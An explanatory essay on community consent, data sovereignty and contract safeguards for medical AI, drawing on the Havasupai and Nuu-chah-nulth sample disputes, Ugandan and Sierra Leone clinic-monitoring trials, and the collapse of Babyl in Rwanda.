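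Between 1990 and 1992, researchers took blood from more than 200 Havasupai people. The diabetes research soon failed, and in November 1991 Markow reported that tribe members' genes varied too little to support a genetic explanation. But researchers at several institutions kept using the samples, producing at least four doctoral dissertations, along with papers on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia. The migration research conflicts with the Havasupai belief that they originated in the Grand Canyon. According to *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* (Kabata, 2024), only 8 of the 23 publications based on the samples concerned diabetes.

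The tribe found out in 2003, when Carletta Tilousi, one of its members, attended a student's dissertation defence. She asked how the researchers had obtained permission and got an unclear answer. That May the tribe banished the university's professors and employees from its reservation.

Accounts of the original consent differ. *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* says all of the roughly 400 donors signed a form allowing research into "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". Kabata mentions the same wording but says the researchers did not seek written informed consent and spoke only of diabetes. If people did sign, the form arguably covered schizophrenia, although they believed they were helping with diabetes. It is hard to see how it covered migration, which isn't a disorder.

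The tribe and 52 of its members filed separate lawsuits in early 2004. The tribe offered to settle for $50 million and the members for $10 million. A lower court dismissed both cases because the claim letters had not given facts to support the demands. The appeals court reversed that decision in November 2008. The parties settled in April 2010, so no court ruled on whether the researchers had broken the terms of consent. According to Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010), the university's governing board paid $700,000 to 41 members. That is about $17,000 each. In a joint statement, the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) announced a formal apology, the return of the blood, scholarships, and a joint search for outside money to build a clinic and a high school.

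The dispute may also have damaged ordinary care. Lawyers for 29 members wrote in 2003 that many of them now feared going to the clinic or giving blood for a diagnosis. The letter was part of a legal claim, but the fear is plausible, and it is dangerous in a community where diabetes is common.

Asking each donor again would have solved only part of the problem, because a finding about the tribe's origins also concerns members who never gave blood. Removing donors' names doesn't protect those members either. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* explains that American rules on human research generally exempt samples that nobody can link to a person, but a group can still suffer stigma if the samples are labeled with its name. Similarly, a company could remove every patient's name from a valley's consultation records and still publish that its people ignore medical advice.

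The Havasupai objected to the use of their own blood to study human history, and a community can reasonably refuse to let a company study its records for unrelated purposes. Scientists can fairly object to suppressing a result, on the grounds that knowledge about human history belongs to everyone and no group should have a veto over the truth. A panel that blocked a finding that the software misses pneumonia would be much harder to defend, since children in other villages depend on it. The agreement should therefore allow safety findings to go to the regulator even if the panel objects.

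### Rules that Indigenous groups have written

A community can give valid consent and still lose control of its data when the data move. In 1985 a researcher at the University of British Columbia collected 833 vials of blood from the Nuu-chah-nulth, a Canadian First Nation, to study arthritis. Kabata reports that the leaders and the individuals signed consent forms. The researcher took the samples to Utah and later to Oxford, where other scientists used them to study viruses and population genetics. The Nuu-chah-nulth learned of this in 2000 and had the samples returned to British Columbia in 2004. They then set up their own research ethics committee.

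Several Indigenous groups have written rules to prevent such cases:

- OCAP, which First Nations in Canada began to develop in the late 1990s, stands for ownership, control, access and possession. Possession means physically holding the data, which makes the other three rights easier to enforce.
- The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.
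- The San Code of Research Ethics, from 2017, asks researchers who work with the San of southern Africa for respect, honesty, fairness and care, and requires them to seek the community's approval.

These take effect through contracts, ethics committees and a community's power to refuse, not as laws in themselves. A team could turn them into the following requirements for training a model on consultation records.

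| Principle | Requirement for consultation records |
|---|---|
| Possession (OCAP) | The records stay on a server run by the community or somebody it has chosen, and the company trains its model there |
| Control (OCAP and CARE) | The panel approves each purpose beforehand; approval to improve referrals does not cover a product for insurers |
| Access (OCAP) | The panel can see its own community's results and a log of everyone who has used the records |
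| Collective benefit (CARE) | The clinic gets the improved model free, or the community gets a share of the income |
| Responsibility and ethics (CARE) | Before publishing, the company asks residents whether a result could shame or endanger them |
| Honesty (San Code) | The company comes back by an agreed date to explain what it found, including failures |

Keeping the records on its own server protects a community only partly, because a model trained there retains what it learned after it leaves the server, sometimes including fragments of the records. So the panel has to use its control before training starts. A small clinic may also secure its server poorly, in which case a university or teaching hospital could hold the records for it.

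Deciding who may use these rights is harder. In 2010, scientists published genetic data from four elderly San people in Namibia, who had agreed in a video recording because they couldn't write. San organisations objected that nobody had asked them for collective consent, and that words such as "Bushmen" were demeaning. The researchers replied that the participants had chosen the terms themselves. Kabata notes that the South African San Council operates only in South Africa, while San people live in several countries. Kabata also cites research finding that San individuals there make their own decisions without asking the council.

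Patients of a public clinic are an even less defined group, because they come from several villages and some arrived last year. A workable rule is that the panel can only add protection. If the panel refuses a use of the data, the company leaves out the whole community's records. If it agrees, the company still needs each patient's consent. A panel that represents people badly could then block useful research, but it could not release anyone's records without their consent.

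Most data protection laws give such a panel no standing. Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, who leads an association of Indigenous women in Chad, says in Eco-Business' *Q&A* that these laws tend to protect individual privacy but neglect what a community holds in common. She wants governments to require free, prior and informed consent for any AI system that affects Indigenous peoples, and ways for communities to challenge or remove harmful content. Until laws change, the contract has to set out the panel's rights.

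### Health data held abroad

The same dispute arises between countries. Francisca Mutapi, a professor of global health at the University of Edinburgh, argued in Semafor that African countries risk supplying raw health data while others build the models and make the money. She cites estimates that 70% to 90% of African cloud traffic goes through facilities outside the continent, which leaves sensitive records subject to foreign law. The estimates cover all cloud traffic, so the share for health records could be quite different.

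In December 2025, Kenya's High Court temporarily suspended the data-sharing part of a $2.5 billion health agreement with the United States after a consumer group challenged it. In May 2026, 155 people from government, universities and business launched a network in Nairobi on AI in health. According to HELINA's *Kenya Launches National Community of Practice to Drive Responsible AI in Healthcare* (2026), the network will campaign for African health data to benefit Africa, and its members agreed that developers must validate tools on Kenyan patients.

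Keeping data in the country has drawbacks. Mutapi herself says that Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity, so a strict ban on foreign processing could cut clinics off from many of the best models. National ownership doesn't guarantee security either. The newsletter CybAfrique makes this point about Uganda, which is taking over health data systems that the United States supported. It argues that the main risks lie in transferring such complicated systems. Storing data in the capital also doesn't give a village any control over it, and a woman who fears that officials will learn her HIV status may prefer to have her records stored abroad.

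A reasonable compromise is to keep full records in the country and send abroad only what each question needs. To advise on a child's fever, a model needs her age and symptoms but not her name or, usually, her village. The contract can require the foreign company to delete each question after answering it and not to train on it, and let local courts impose penalties. A ministry can also run a freely downloadable model on its own machines and test whether any loss of quality matters for the task.

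### Does community oversight improve care?

No large trial has tested whether a residents' panel makes medical AI safer, but three trials have tested community monitoring of ordinary clinics.

Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson published the most famous trial of this kind in 2009. They randomly chose 25 of 50 rural health facilities in Uganda for the programme. Local organisations gave residents a report card on their facility, showing, for example, how long patients waited. Residents and staff met separately and then together, and agreed on what each side would do. After a year, these facilities had 20% more outpatient visits than the others. Deaths of children under five were a third lower, at 97 per 1,000 compared with 144. A cheaper version, which encouraged people to take part but gave them no information about staff performance, had no effect on care or health.

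Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson later tested a very similar programme in 376 Ugandan health centres and surveyed more than 14,000 households. Treatment quality and patient satisfaction improved modestly. Child deaths and the use of clinics did not change, and the researchers found no sign that citizen monitoring had caused the improvement in treatment. The larger trial is the better guide to what a national programme would achieve, because chance has more influence on a result from 25 facilities. However, child mortality in Uganda had also fallen sharply between the trials, which left less room for improvement.

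In Sierra Leone, Darin Christensen and colleagues randomly assigned 254 government clinics to community monitoring, awards for good staff, or neither. Both programmes increased patients' satisfaction and their use of the clinics, and monitoring reduced deaths of children under five by 38%. When Ebola arrived about two years after the programmes began, areas with either programme reported about 60% more cases, and fewer of the patients died. The researchers concluded that reports rose because sick people thought better of their clinic and were more willing to come forward, not because more people were infected.

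The early Ugandan results suggest that a panel overseeing AI will achieve little if it meets without figures. Figures matter more for software than for staff, because residents can see that a nurse is absent but not that a pneumonia was missed. The panel needs its own report card showing the results of follow-up calls, the number of refusals, and referrals broken down by distance. The supplier also has to attend, since a nurse can't promise to retrain a model, and the panel needs the power to suspend the software if the supplier does nothing.

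Given the results of the larger Ugandan trial, projects should not treat a panel as proof of safety or as a reason to do less clinical testing. In Sierra Leone, the most striking benefit appeared during a crisis. If a faulty update makes the AI start sending sick children home, families who trust the clinic will probably come back and complain sooner. But staff awards also helped in Sierra Leone, so part of the benefit may come from paying attention to health workers. A project with a small budget should therefore not spend all of it on meetings.

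### Babyl in Rwanda

Neither a panel nor a good model helps much if the supplier disappears. Babylon, a British company, began offering consultations by phone in Rwanda in 2016 under the name Babyl. In March 2020 it signed a ten-year partnership with the government that opened the service to everyone over 12. Postelnicu reported in *Babylon inks 10-year partnership with Rwandan government* that the community health insurance scheme would pay for the appointments. In December 2021, when Babylon added an AI tool for assessing symptoms, it had 2.6 million registered patients in Rwanda and was completing up to 4,000 consultations a day. Furere, Absolomon and colleagues report in *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* that the service eventually reached 450 of the country's 510 primary care facilities.

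Babyl's care was good. In *The Medium Matters* (Steiny Wellsjo, Gertler and colleagues, 2025), trained actors presented the same symptoms to Babyl and to ordinary clinics in 2,532 visits. Babyl's doctors and nurses treated malaria as well as the clinics did, and were almost 30 percentage points more likely to treat a respiratory infection correctly. Clinic staff were more likely to prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic when the patient asked for one than when the patient didn't, but Babyl's staff were not.

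The parent company had a net loss of $221 million in 2022, and a rescue merger collapsed on 7 August 2023. Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy, winding down Babyl Rwanda* reports that staff were told by email the same day that the company would wind down the Rwandan service while looking for a buyer. Two American subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy two days later. Yet on 21 August, The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023) quoted Babyl's managing director saying that operations were continuing without interruption. A former employee told allAfrica that operations had stopped around 7 September.

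The health ministry advised people to go to their nearest health facility. Most patients could, but they lost a quicker and cheaper service. Vota (2025), in *Babyl Paradox*, writes that 20% of the population lost access overnight. That figure counts everyone registered, but by August 2020 only about half of those registered had used the service.

*Evaluating the digital health technology landscape in sub-Saharan Africa* attributes Babyl's closure to its parent company's finances and describes the service as successfully integrated into the health system. Furere and colleagues instead say that the service stopped for a "system redesign", and blame its dependence on donors and its separation from the rest of the health system. Their interviews ended in January 2023, months before the closure was announced, so the interviews can't establish why it happened. The parent company's collapse best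 explains the timing, while Babyl's weak links with clinics may help explain why nobody could simply take over the service.

Vota concludes that such services need local owners from the start. Local ownership would have protected Babyl from decisions made in London, but local companies go bankrupt too. Mark Mugarura, who appears to have worked for Babyl, wrote in reply to the article that the business had taken on too much debt too early, and that phone consultations are hard to run at a profit.

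How Babyl handled patient records is the least clear part of its history. TelemedicineABC's *Building Equitable, Nationwide Healthcare in Rwanda*, a marketing page by former Babyl staff, says that the service linked each record to a national identity number and sent consultation notes with referrals. But health workers told Furere and colleagues that they could not see Babyl's records when its patients arrived. Researchers have since analysed about 3.9 million consultations with the names removed, so a copy survived, but a nurse cannot use anonymised data to check what a patient was taking. The ministry has since launched its own platform, e-Buzima, which shares records between public facilities, according to The New Times' *Rwanda launches AI-powered mobile apps to improve health services*.

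### Exit terms a ministry could demand

Telecare Aware noted that in the American bankruptcy, only creditors with collateral had some chance of being paid. A ministry that has only a promise from the company could likewise rank behind secured lenders. Exit terms therefore have to take effect while the company is still financially healthy, so that the ministry already has the records, the money and the right to continue the service if the company fails.

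| What happened or could have happened in Rwanda | Term to demand | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The service stopped a month after the email to staff | Six months' notice, and an immediate warning if the parent misses a debt payment or looks for a buyer | Read the parent company's accounts every quarter, as well as the local subsidiary's |
| The parent's money ran out | A reserve in a local account that the company's creditors cannot claim | Ask the bank to confirm the balance |
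| Clinics could not see the records | A copy for the ministry every night, in a standard format | Restore it on another machine and find ten patients |
| The software belonged to the parent | A right to keep using and changing the software, with the code deposited with a third party | Have another firm rebuild the system from the deposit |
| More than 600 staff faced losing their jobs | A right to hire the clinical staff directly | Keep an up-to-date list of roles and salaries |
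| A buyer could have acquired the data | A clause that patient records are not company property and that a new owner needs new permission | Have a local insolvency lawyer confirm that it would hold |

Some countries already require part of this. The *National EMR Minimum Standards* from Rwanda's Ministry of Health lists a common format for exchanging records, logs of who has opened them, a way to recover lost data, and a compliance assessment.

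The reserve can be estimated from the number of consultations. Suppose, for illustration, that each one costs $2 to provide. At 4,000 consultations a day, six days a week, 26 weeks of care would be 624,000 consultations and cost about $1.25 million. A small local company may be unable to set aside that much, in which case the term would favour large foreign suppliers. The ministry could instead build the reserve from a charge of 20 cents per consultation. This would take five years at the same volume, and patients would have less protection in the meantime.

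When software is built on another company's language model, the supplier can't deposit the model because it doesn't own it. The contract should therefore also require the supplier to deposit its instructions, thresholds and test cases, and to show once a year that a second model passes the same tests. Otherwise, the clinic could lose its software because of a decision by a company that has no contract with the ministry.

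### When health workers start before anyone has asked

All these terms depend on somebody asking for permission before the software arrives. Last Mile Health reports a 2026 survey by the Community Health Impact Coalition in which 80% of more than 200 community health workers in 12 countries were already using AI tools in their daily work. Half the respondents had received no training or only very brief training, and one in six did not feel confident about when to question or override the software.

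The sample is small, about 17 people per country, and such surveys tend to reach workers with good phones and connections, so 80% may be too high for community health workers in general. Five in six workers apparently felt confident, but that figure may be too reassuring, because the health workers in the Nigerian trial were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

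Governments are often not in charge of the organised projects either. Miller summarises a survey of 28 charities that run community health worker programmes in 18 countries. Among these charities, 61% were piloting AI tools. Of the AI projects under way, 19% had no government involvement and none belonged solely to a government.

Asking workers which AI tools they use, for what, and what they type in, anonymously and with a promise that nobody will be punished, is more useful than a ban. A ban would be hard to enforce on workers' own phones and would probably lead them to hide what they do. The team can then tell residents what it has learned and decide with the panel which uses should stop and which can continue. Typing patients' names into a public chatbot should stop at once, and so should changing a dose based only on a chatbot's answer. Translating a leaflet can continue if somebody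 checks the translation. Advice on diagnosis could continue for a fixed period, perhaps three months, while the team tests the tool and a supervisor reviews a sample of cases. It would then stop unless the panel had approved it.

Permission given after launch is weaker than permission given in advance. Once a health worker depends on a chatbot, she may lose the only advice she can get at night if the village refuses it. The panel can refuse freely only if the project offers her an alternative, such as a clinician she can call. Even then, the village cannot take back what workers have already typed into a foreign company's system, and residents should know this before they decide.
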